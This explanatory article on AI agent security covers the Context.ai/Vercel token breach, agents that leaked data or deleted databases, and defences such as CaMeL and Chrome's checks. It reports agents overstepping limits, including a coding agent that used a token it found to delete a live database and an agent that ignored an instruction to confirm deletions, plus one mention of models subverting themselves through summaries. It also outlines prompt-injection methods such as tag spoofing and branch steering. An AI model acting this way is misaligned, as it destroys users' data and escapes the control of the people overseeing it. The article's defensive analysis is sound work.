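Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) and the bulletin from Vercel (2026) together give this sequence:

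1. At least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a company Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
2. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its systems on Amazon's cloud service. It now thinks the intruder probably also took OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.
3. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail, files and calendars, and took over the employee's account there.
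4. From the Google account, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account and then an internal Vercel environment.
5. The attacker moved through Vercel's systems, listing and decrypting customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and API keys. Vercel's customers can mark a variable as sensitive, and Vercel then stores it in a form that nobody can read back. The attacker read variables that customers had left unmarked, but Vercel found no evidence that the attacker obtained any marked as sensitive.

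Suppose the dental clinic's booking site runs on Vercel, and its developer stored the patient database's password without marking it as sensitive. The attacker could use the password to open the database without going through Vercel again. Deleting the site from Vercel wouldn't help, because the password would still work. Vercel therefore told customers to replace exposed credentials before deleting anything.

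The bulletins don't explain how the attacker got from the stolen token to the account takeover. An OAuth token doesn't normally reveal the password or let someone log in as the user. A thief who could read the employee's mail could request a password reset from another service and open the link, but neither company says this happened. They also don't list the scopes that "Allow All" included.

Context.ai says it stopped the intrusion in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the servers that ran the suite. But shutting down a server doesn't disable tokens copied from it, which work until they expire or someone revokes them. Context.ai learned of the token theft in April, partly from Vercel, and its statement doesn't mention revoking users' tokens in March.

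The companies emphasise different failures. Context.ai points out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Vercel describes a wider compromise of Context.ai's Google application that may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. These accounts are compatible, because Context.ai lost the token and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed that token broad access.

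Vercel initially identified what it called a limited subset of affected customers. It then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional affected accounts, as well as a few compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to this breach. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many more companies. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October without publishing a total number of victims.

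### What other investigators reported

Neither company has confirmed how the intruder got into Context.ai. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, malware that collects saved passwords, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. The employee had apparently been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen records included Google Workspace credentials and logins for several other services. The theft would explain the March intrusion, but Hudson Rock says only that the two may be connected.

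Trend Micro, another security company, also dates the start of the attack to the February infection. An earlier version of its analysis put it around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the suite. Early reconstructions of a breach often change, so it is safer to rely on the bulletins where they cover the same point.

Investigators also disagree about what the employee connected. Context.ai says the employee signed up for the suite. OX Security says the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in with the company account. The employee may have done both. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security says the extension had a separate OAuth grant for reading Google Drive files. Google removed the extension from the Chrome Web Store on 27 March.

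Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, claimed responsibility and offered to sell the stolen data for $2 million. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thinks this was probably an impostor.

### An old problem with more at stake

Arcade, a company that works on security for agents, calls the failure a "decades-old pattern". An outside application stores long-lived tokens with broad permissions for many users, so an attacker who breaches the application can enter all their accounts. According to Arcade, the breach involved no prompt injection and no flaw in a language model or in MCP. An attacker could have stolen the same tokens from a company that stored them for a calendar add-on.

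Blasco agrees that the attack needed no new AI technique and compares it to earlier token thefts through the software suppliers Salesloft Drift and Gainsight. But he thinks agents make the problem worse, because the companies that offer them hold tokens with wide scopes for many services and are often young, without mature security programmes.

Agents give people a reason to grant wider access. Unlike the maker of a calendar add-on, the maker of a general assistant doesn't know in advance whether a request will involve a spreadsheet, an email or a customer record, so it is easier to ask for everything at the start. Users benefit too, because personal agents can do more with more access, as CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* notes. An agent that works overnight also needs access that lasts.

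Credentials are also concentrated in one place when people run agents themselves. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that many users of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, had left its administrative page open to the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026). On a misconfigured installation, a stranger could read every credential the agent used, including OAuth secrets and the keys to other services.

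Arcade is right about how the Vercel breach happened, and Blasco gives a good reason to expect more like it. But Arcade and Blasco's company both sell protection against such attacks, and one breach isn't enough evidence that AI tools lose tokens more often than other software. The argument that agents make breaches more damaging depends on how many tokens they hold and how much access each one gives. Agent makers can limit both by asking for each permission only when a task first needs it.

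### Bank balances in the company Slack

Wide access can also cause harm without an attack. In October 2026, the technology founder and investor Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had "posted my personal bank balances into our company Slack" under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the post as a monthly financial audit. It listed card payments and the costs of a home gym Mac was building in a barn, including the drains for the septic tank. The agent apologised and offered to delete the post, but it had already been sharing his finances with the company's executive team.

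Mac was using Grok Bot, a product from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) describes it as a set of always-on agents that can log in to workplace applications. Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot* explains that a user can create several bots with different roles, but all of them work on one cloud computer. That computer holds the browser sessions, files and applications.

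*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to this shared computer. A bot that a user thinks of as a private accountant may be able to use the Slack login that another bot needs for work. Giving the bots different names and instructions doesn't limit which logins each can use.

The agent also had to choose the wrong destination. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian report on agents that leak data and buy things without permission, says the agent confused the names of two chats. If so, this was a grounding failure, like pressing the right button under the wrong dentist's name. A person can make the same mistake, but most people keep bank statements and work chat in separate windows and would notice which one they were typing in.

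Narrow permissions on each account might not have prevented the leak. Read-only access to a bank account stops an agent from spending the money, but if the agent can also post to Slack, it can publish the balance. Users therefore have to consider what an agent's permissions allow in combination, which is difficult when they grant them weeks apart on different companies' approval screens.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

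On 24 April 2026, five days after Vercel's announcement, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how it happened. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two credentials didn't match.

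The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete the company's data. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live volume and the backups that Railway kept in it.

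The most recent other backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to a summary on daily.dev.

Crane wrote his account while the data was still missing, and he was angry with both suppliers, but Railway confirms the central facts. In the company's account, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any automated script. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to the API.

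Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it has a record of its reasons. The explanation does fit the sequence of events. The agent made the deletion despite an instruction not to run destructive commands that the user had not requested.

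Crane blames the token and the backups more than the model, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also reports. That seems right as advice for other companies, because they can control what a token permits. Models have improved since Claude Opus 4.6 and may guess less often, but a company still can't predict when one will.

Other people have had similar accidents. During a freeze on changes in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, but the agent then ignored her instruction to ask for confirmation, and she had to run to the computer to stop it (Goldman, 2026).

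*Agents of Chaos*, a study of agent security, argues that autonomy and access can turn small conceptual mistakes into irreversible actions, as these cases illustrate. A chatbot that confuses staging with the live system gives bad advice, but an agent with a suitable token can act on the same mistake before anyone reads its explanation.

### A calendar token and an "allow all" token

Suppose the dental clinic's office manager connects an AI assistant to her work Google account so it can tell her each morning who is coming in. She could grant it a token that can only read her calendar, or click "allow all". In this example, "allow all" would let the assistant read, send and delete mail, edit the calendar, and edit and share files.

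| What goes wrong | Calendar-reading token | "Allow all" token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token | Reads patients' names, appointment times and notes<br>Learns when the manager is away<br>Uses the details to write convincing scam messages | Does all of this, and searches her mail and files for passwords and patient records<br>Sends invoices in her name<br>Requests password resets elsewhere and deletes the emails about them |
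| The agent makes a mistake | Gives her the wrong time<br>Reads the wrong person's calendar<br>Includes a private appointment in its summary | Cancels the wrong patient's appointment<br>Emails a patient's file to someone with a similar name<br>Deletes messages or overwrites a shared spreadsheet |

Someone who steals the calendar token can see confidential information, namely patients' names and the reasons for their visits, but can't change anything, and the clinic can work out fairly quickly what was exposed. If someone stole an "allow all" token, the clinic would have to check the mail, the files and every other service that sends password resets to that address.

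A misled agent can do much the same damage as a thief with the same token, as the attacks through planted emails showed. The mistaken agent in the table has no harmful goal, but it can still do serious harm with ordinary actions. Because it uses a valid token for the kinds of actions the manager approved, security software that looks for intruders may not flag it.

### Narrower scopes and shorter lifetimes

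The most direct remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions its task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long applied the principle to software acting for a person as well as to the person. For the morning summary, the clinic's assistant needs to read one calendar. To find a free hour for a meeting, it can use a narrower Google permission that shows when someone is busy but not why.

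Narrow scopes make the assistant less convenient. When the manager asks it to move an appointment, it has to stop and request permission to edit. If this happens several times a day, she may click "allow all" to end the interruptions, or approve each request without reading it.

Developers face the same temptation. A thread started by the user brezzy1337 on Railway's support forum describes a deletion that failed because an OAuth token lacked the administrator scope. The reply suggested either adding that scope or using a personal token, which skips the scope check. The restriction had worked as intended, but the quickest fix was to switch to a more dangerous token.

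Scopes also help only if the service offers sensible ones and explains them. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no useful limits and that nothing warned him what his domain token could do. Railway's *Public API* does describe narrower tokens, including a project token that works in only one environment. A project token limited to staging should have protected the live database, but it would not have been limited to changing domains.

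A stolen or forgotten token can do less harm if it expires sooner. If the token in PocketOS's file had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. It is less certain that a shorter lifetime would have helped Vercel, because neither company has said when the attacker used the stolen token or whether it was an access token or a refresh token. Short-lived access tokens do little good if the thief also has a refresh token that lasts for months and whatever credentials the application uses to identify itself.

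But if refresh tokens expire, the manager has to log in again every so often, and an assistant that works overnight might stop without anyone noticing until morning. A clinic could reasonably accept these interruptions for access to patients' files and use a longer token lifetime for a calendar that shows only free hours. Neither setting prevents a fast mistake like the one at PocketOS, where the agent needed a valid token for only nine seconds.

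### Approval by an administrator

When the Vercel employee clicked "Allow All", they put at risk customers who had probably never heard of Context.ai. Companies that use Google Workspace can have administrators, rather than individual employees, decide which outside applications may access company data. An administrator who reviewed Context.ai's request could have refused it or allowed it only for certain scopes.

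Administrators then have to review the requests, and an employee who wants to try an AI tool may wait a week. Some will copy company documents into a personal account instead, where the company can't see them. An administrator at a small clinic may also know no more about Context.ai's security than the employee does. Approval works best when administrators answer narrow requests quickly and take more time over broad ones.

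Approval is also no use if nobody reviews it later. Context.ai shut down the suite in March, but shutting down a product doesn't remove the access its users have granted. Vercel's bulletin gives the identifier of Context.ai's Google application and urges administrators to look for it in their accounts. Regularly checking for unused applications would let administrators remove some of these grants before a thief can exploit them.

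Vercel also made new environment variables sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News, which limits what an intruder can find. Developers can't look up a value they have forgotten, but the change protects customers even if another employee connects another poorly secured tool.

### A separate identity for each agent

Mac's colleagues saw his bank balances in a Slack message under his name. If the finance agent had had its own Slack account, the message would have carried the agent's name. More usefully, Mac could have invited that account to only one private channel. The agent might still have confused the names, but Slack would have rejected a post to a channel the agent couldn't access.

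The clinic could do the same by giving its scheduling assistant an account with access to the appointment calendar and its billing assistant an account with access to invoices. If someone stole the scheduling assistant's token, the clinic could revoke it without disconnecting the billing assistant or locking the manager out of her mail.

Someone has to create these accounts, pay for them where the software charges per user, and close them when the agent is no longer in use, since a forgotten account remains a standing risk. The agents' credentials also have to be stored separately, because separate accounts achieve little if the agents share a computer on which each can open the others' sessions, as Grok Bot's design seems to allow.

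Giving the agent a separate identity also makes logs more useful. If the agent works through the manager's browser session, any appointment it cancels appears in the clinic's records as cancelled by her. A better record would include the agent's name, the person it was acting for, the permission it used and the request that led to the action. The clinic could then tell whether the manager cancelled the appointment, the agent misunderstood her, or a thief used the agent's token.

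Fortune (2026) gives an example of how hard it is to trace an agent's actions across several companies. A person asks an agent to find a shirt, and the agent buys it. Each company involved has a record of its own part of the purchase, but no record connects the charge to the original request, which was only to look. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also require the user's authorization to be limited and revocable, and would give NIST a role.

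Logs can show the extent of a leak. Vercel found the additional affected accounts by checking records of who had read environment variables. Detailed logs also contain private information, including what users asked their agents to do, so the clinic has to protect the logs and decide how long to keep them.

### How MCP handles authorization

The Model Context Protocol includes several of these remedies. Its authorization rules are optional and build on OAuth. If the clinic runs an MCP server for its calendar and requires a login, the manager's assistant connects like this:

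1. The assistant contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and points it to a small file that describes how to get access.
2. The file names the service that handles the clinic's logins. The assistant fetches a second file from that service to find out where to send the manager and where to collect a token. This is the discovery process that Cloudflare's readiness scanner looks for.
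3. The manager logs in and approves the scopes that the assistant requests, such as reading the calendar.
4. The assistant receives a token that works only for this particular MCP server, which rejects any other.
5. If the manager later asks the assistant to move an appointment, the server can reply that the token's scope is insufficient, and the assistant can ask her for the additional permission.

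The last step means the assistant doesn't have to ask for everything at the start. Each token is also tied to one server, so a malicious MCP server that receives the assistant's token can't use it at the clinic's server. The specification forbids servers from forwarding tokens they receive to other services.

Companies still have to choose narrow scopes and short lifetimes for tokens. Crane feared that Railway's MCP server had the same weaknesses as its API tokens, but according to daily.dev's summary, the server uses short-lived tokens and asks users to approve specific scopes. An agent that connects this way doesn't need a permanent token stored in a file. It could still use one it found, though, so PocketOS would also have had to delete the old token.

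MCP's rules also cover only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. To read a user's Gmail, the server needs a separate token from Google, which it has to store. A company that runs such a server for thousands of users is in the same position as Context.ai was. An intruder who gets into its storage can take the Google tokens, however securely the agents connect to the server.

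## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

Current models ignore most planted instructions, but an attacker who can keep trying still gets some through. Agent makers therefore also restrict which actions the software around the model will carry out, so that a misled agent can do less harm. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. Google later used some of the same ideas to protect Chrome's browsing agent.

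### How often attacks succeed against current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results from tests on several kinds of work. In each test, the agent came across planted instructions during a task, and the attack succeeded if the agent followed them.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Source of the attacks | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
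|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Fixed set from public competitions | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Browser use | 10 per scenario | Fixed set, developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by screen | 200 per scenario | Automatic attacker, optimised on these scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
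| Coding | 200 per scenario | Automatic attacker, optimised on these scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 was operating a screen, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it was calling tools. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

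Scores on a fixed set of attacks go out of date. In an earlier version of the benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In the September version, which has 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, the same model's figure is 4.8%. Other details of the test also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

The coding result looks much worse than the others, mainly because of an unrelated safety measure. When a request to Fable 5.1 resembles hacking, Anthropic's software may pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without following a planted instruction. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks also involved older models. Passing requests to older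 models to prevent misuse therefore made the product easier to mislead, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

Anthropic considers the coding test harsher than real conditions, because an attacker normally doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about an agent inside a company, but it applies less to a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own account. Radware's researchers refined the ShadowLeak email this way until it worked every time.

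OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because they are averages over many attempts and don't include the share of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated attacker acting as the user and trying to override the model's rules directly succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

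Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models by June 2026, according to a comparison by the technology news site VentureBeat. The security company PromptArmor has tested the newer Gemini 4 Carbon on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark in which attacks on that model succeed. If so, the model resists familiar attacks well, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that work.

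Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model became easier to mislead with text that users paste. A pasted prompt was one way to start Check Point's attack on ChatGPT. This weakness is hard to train away because it is reasonable for a model to treat pasted text as the user's own request.

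### A small failure rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a low rate grows quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark) | 0.7% | 6.8% | 50% |
| 2.64% (Fable 5.1, browser use without safeguards) | 23% | 93% | Almost 100% |
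| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Repeated attacks are not independent, because the result of one attempt helps predict the result of the next. With ten independent attempts per scenario, Fable 5.1's browser result would imply at least one successful attack in about 26 of the 110 scenarios. Only 10 scenarios had one, because the successes clustered in a few vulnerable scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the measured success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

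The table therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps repeating a trick that doesn't work, and understates it for one who learns from each failure, because p then rises with practice.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If 0.07% of attempts succeed, the email would mislead 0.7 agents on average. But many of those agents would run on the same model, so an email that misleads one will probably mislead others, and the likely outcomes are no victims or quite a few.

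No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios when Anthropic's full safeguards were on. At 95% confidence, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.7%. The attacks were also a fixed set, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tailored them to the safeguards.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

An agent's maker can mark untrusted text before the model reads it, a technique called spotlighting. Chrome for Developers describes two versions. In the first, the agent's software puts the text between tags such as `<untrusted>` and `</untrusted>`. This adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in a review and make the rest of the review look trusted. In the second, the software converts the text to Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. This prevents the attacker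 from inserting a working tag but makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode and read any planted instruction, so it may follow the instruction.

Separate filters can catch some attacks that the model misses. Anthropic's products use probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Auto mode, now the default in the programming tool Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. In the coding test, the probes alone reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, although the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

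Filters also tend to do worse once attackers know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### One email task through CaMeL

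Databases once had a similar problem. If a website inserted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could add commands of their own. Programmers now prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied this kind of separation to agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025. In their system, CaMeL, one model plans the task as a short program, using only the user's request. Another model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks the developer's rules before every tool call.

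Suppose Maria Lopez asks her assistant to "send the clinic the insurance form it asked for in its last email". In simplified form, the planning model might write:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Riverside Dental")
answer = read_untrusted(email, "Which form, and which address?")
form = find_file(answer.form_name)
send_email(to=answer.address, attachment=form)
```

The task then proceeds like this:

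1. The planning model writes the whole program before any model has read the email. It never sees the email's text, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and marks its contents as coming from an outside sender.
3. The reading model looks for the form's name and the address. If the email contains an instruction to forward Maria's last fifty messages, nothing happens, because this model can't send anything and the program has no such step.
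4. The planted text can still corrupt the answer. The reading model might return an attacker's address and the name of Maria's tax return. The interpreter records that both values came from the email.
5. Before it runs `send_email`, the interpreter applies the developer's rule. In this example, private files may go only to addresses that Maria supplied or has in her contacts. The attacker's address fails the check, so the interpreter stops and asks her.

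The attack fails at step 5 even though it has completely misled the reading model. Earlier proposals also separated a planning model from a reading model, but an attacker could still change the values passed between them. CaMeL closes that gap by recording where each value came from.

The same rule also interrupts Maria when the email is genuine and the clinic has a new address for forms. She could avoid that question by telling the assistant to use the address in her contacts. But the assistant would still take the form's name from the email, so the developer would need another rule to stop the assistant from sending her tax return to the clinic.

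### What CaMeL costs and what it cannot prevent

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens per task. These results are from early 2025, and current models probably write better plans, which should narrow the gap in completed tasks. Someone also has to write sensible rules for every tool, and the benchmark scores don't measure that work.

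Better models can't recover all the lost tasks, because some require the agent to take instructions from what it reads. If Maria says "do whatever the receptionist asks in her email", the planning model can't write the steps without seeing the email. The work of ChatGPT's Deep Research is similarly hard to plan in advance, since each source may determine what to look up next. A CaMeL agent would have been less flexible at research, but it would have withstood the ShadowLeak email, because a plan to summarise messages has no step for opening the attacker's address.

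CaMeL doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are true. If Maria asks for a summary of the clinic's email, planted text can still put a scammer's phone number into the summary without any tool call breaking a rule, and she may call that number.

Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. Suppose a plan opens a public web page once for each unread message from Maria's doctor. The page's owner could learn how many of these messages she has by counting the visits, even though no request contains private text. Radware's ZombieAgent attack sent data through the agent's choice of which fixed addresses to open.

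The planning model can also make mistakes without being attacked. No attacker was involved when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, and CaMeL would allow a bad plan based on an honest request unless a rule prohibited the deletion. Even an agent's own notes may be unsafe. When an agent runs short of context space, it summarises its work and continues from the summary. Willison notes that OpenAI caught some of its models deliberately subverting themselves through these summaries during training. Software that trusts everything the planning model writes would not catch this.

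### Later designs based on CaMeL's approach

Researchers have since tried to keep CaMeL's guarantees while giving the agent more freedom. Microsoft's FIDES, from 2025, lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. FIDES labels all data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and replaces untrusted text with placeholders before the planner sees it. The planner can send a separate model a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether the clinic has confirmed the appointment, and get back only a yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't put a new instruction into it.

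Websites are harder to plan for than email because an agent normally has to look at a page before it can choose what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster and colleagues, published in January 2026, describes a planner that writes out all possible branches in advance, so text on the page can't add an action to the plan. For a booking, one branch might close a cookie notice if one appears, and another might choose a later time if the first is taken.

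But the page still influences which branch the agent takes. An attacker could display a false "fully booked" notice so that the agent books a more expensive appointment that the plan allowed as an alternative. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and say it needs further defences.

The design kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on the OSWorld benchmark, a far larger loss than CaMeL's seven points on AgentDojo. Few makers of general browsing agents would accept that loss, but the design could suit a narrow job, such as submitting the same insurance form every week.

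WebMCP could solve the planning problem only for tools that the agent's maker had already reviewed. The agent can see from a site's tools which actions are possible before it starts, but the site also writes the tools' descriptions, and the planner would have to read them. The agent therefore could not plan safely around the tools on an unfamiliar page.

### How Chrome restricts its own agent

In December 2025, Google described the protections for Chrome's browsing agent in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Unlike CaMeL, Chrome lets the planning model read web pages and change its plan as it goes. Chrome tries to limit the resulting risk by restricting origins, using a second model to check actions, and asking the user questions.

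**Origins.** For each task, Chrome keeps one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Suppose a patient asks the agent to book a dental appointment near her office. The agent might be allowed to read a map site and to read and operate the clinic's site. If a review on the clinic's site contains an instruction to open her webmail, the agent must first get that origin added to a list. A separate check, which has no access to the untrusted pages, decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. It should reject the webmail origin, because booking the appointment doesn't require her email.

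This restores some of the separation between sites that an agent in a logged-in browser otherwise removes. It doesn't help much when a task needs both sites. If the patient asks the agent to find her insurance number in her webmail and enter it in the clinic's form, both origins are on the lists. The lists can't distinguish the insurance number from a private letter in the same mailbox. CaMeL could apply different rules to them if the developer had written such rules.

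Before the agent acts, a second Gemini model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page's contents, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner has to propose a different one, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

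The critic can't see the page, which limits the mistakes it can catch. It could notice that the agent is about to book 14:30 when the user asked for a time after 15:00, but it probably couldn't notice that the Book button belongs to another dentist, because only the page shows that.

**Questions to the user.** Chrome asks for permission before the agent visits sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, or signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. The model doesn't see the password. Chrome also asks before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

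Google's account describes the design without giving attack success rates. The company offers up to $20,000 to researchers who find serious ways past the protections, but a reward programme doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The critic is a language model and can make mistakes. To show how much each protection adds, Google would have to publish results with it switched on and off, as Anthropic does for its probes.

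### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL and Chrome's protections require considerable engineering. Meta proposed a simpler test in October 2025, the *Agents Rule of Two*. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

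If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or there must be some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers any harmful change as well as data theft.

A clinic could apply the rule to its own assistant in an afternoon. If the assistant reads incoming mail and patients' records, it can draft replies, but a receptionist must send them. An assistant that emails a weekly report based only on the clinic's own figures can run unattended, because no outsider writes its input.

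An agent with two of the properties can still do harm. An assistant that only reads mail and answers questions can pass on a false payment address. The PocketOS agent apparently read nothing an attacker had written, so the rule would have let it work unsupervised. The rule also assumes that a new session starts without attacker input, but ZombieAgent saved its instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Anyone applying the rule must therefore count stored memories as possible attacker input.

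The rule is most useful to people who can inspect or control all of an agent's tools, because others may not know about an outbound connection such as ChatGPT's package service.

### Asking the user first

All three approaches rely on user confirmation when software can't decide safely. Confirmation can stop mistakes as well as attacks. A patient who sees "Thursday at 14:30, cancellation fee €40" before the agent books can refuse a wrong time, whether the agent misread the calendar or followed a planted instruction. Confirmation is especially valuable for payments and deletions, which may be impossible to reverse.

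The software has to enforce the pause for approval. The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox had been told to ask first but ignored the instruction. If the mail software had held each deletion until she approved it, the agent's mistake would have had no effect.

People also approve requests out of habit. In *Alice in Warningland*, from 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Firefox users clicked through a third of certificate warnings. Whether people heed a warning therefore seems to depend partly on its design and on how often warnings appear.

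More recently, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has just approved thirty harmless commands is likely to look less closely at the next one.

Even a careful user can judge only what the dialog shows. If a malicious WebMCP tool has copied the name and description of the clinic's booking tool, "Allow book_consultation?" looks the same as it would for the real tool. Showing the recipient, the amount and the data that will leave the account helps, if these details come from the actual request and not from the agent's summary. The user may still not know whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the clinic.

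Confirmations also slow the work down. A question that takes five seconds to answer can delay a task for hours if the user is in a meeting, and an agent running overnight may make no progress until morning. People who face too many delays are more likely to turn confirmations off. Auto mode in Claude Code asks for fewer confirmations by letting a classifier approve routine actions, but the classifier sometimes makes mistakes.

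The most sensible compromise is probably to let the agent do reversible things without asking and to require confirmation only for actions with lasting effects, such as adding a payee, messaging an outsider or permanently deleting data. Reading a page or saving a draft rarely needs confirmation.

### What site owners, agent makers and employers can do

A site's owner can't control which model a visitor uses or what else the agent can access. The clinic can check each booking on its server, ask for confirmation of expensive actions and give patients time to cancel. It can also display reviews in a separate, clearly labelled part of the page and add an "untrusted" label to tools that return them.

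The agent's maker has the most options because it controls the model, the tools and the software between them. It can restrict origins, filter incoming text, track where data came from and enforce confirmations outside the model. It should also test the complete product, since the older models behind Fable 5.1 accounted for most of the successful attacks. Chrome for Developers also recommends monitoring agents in use for signs of an attack, such as a sudden jump in text tokens.

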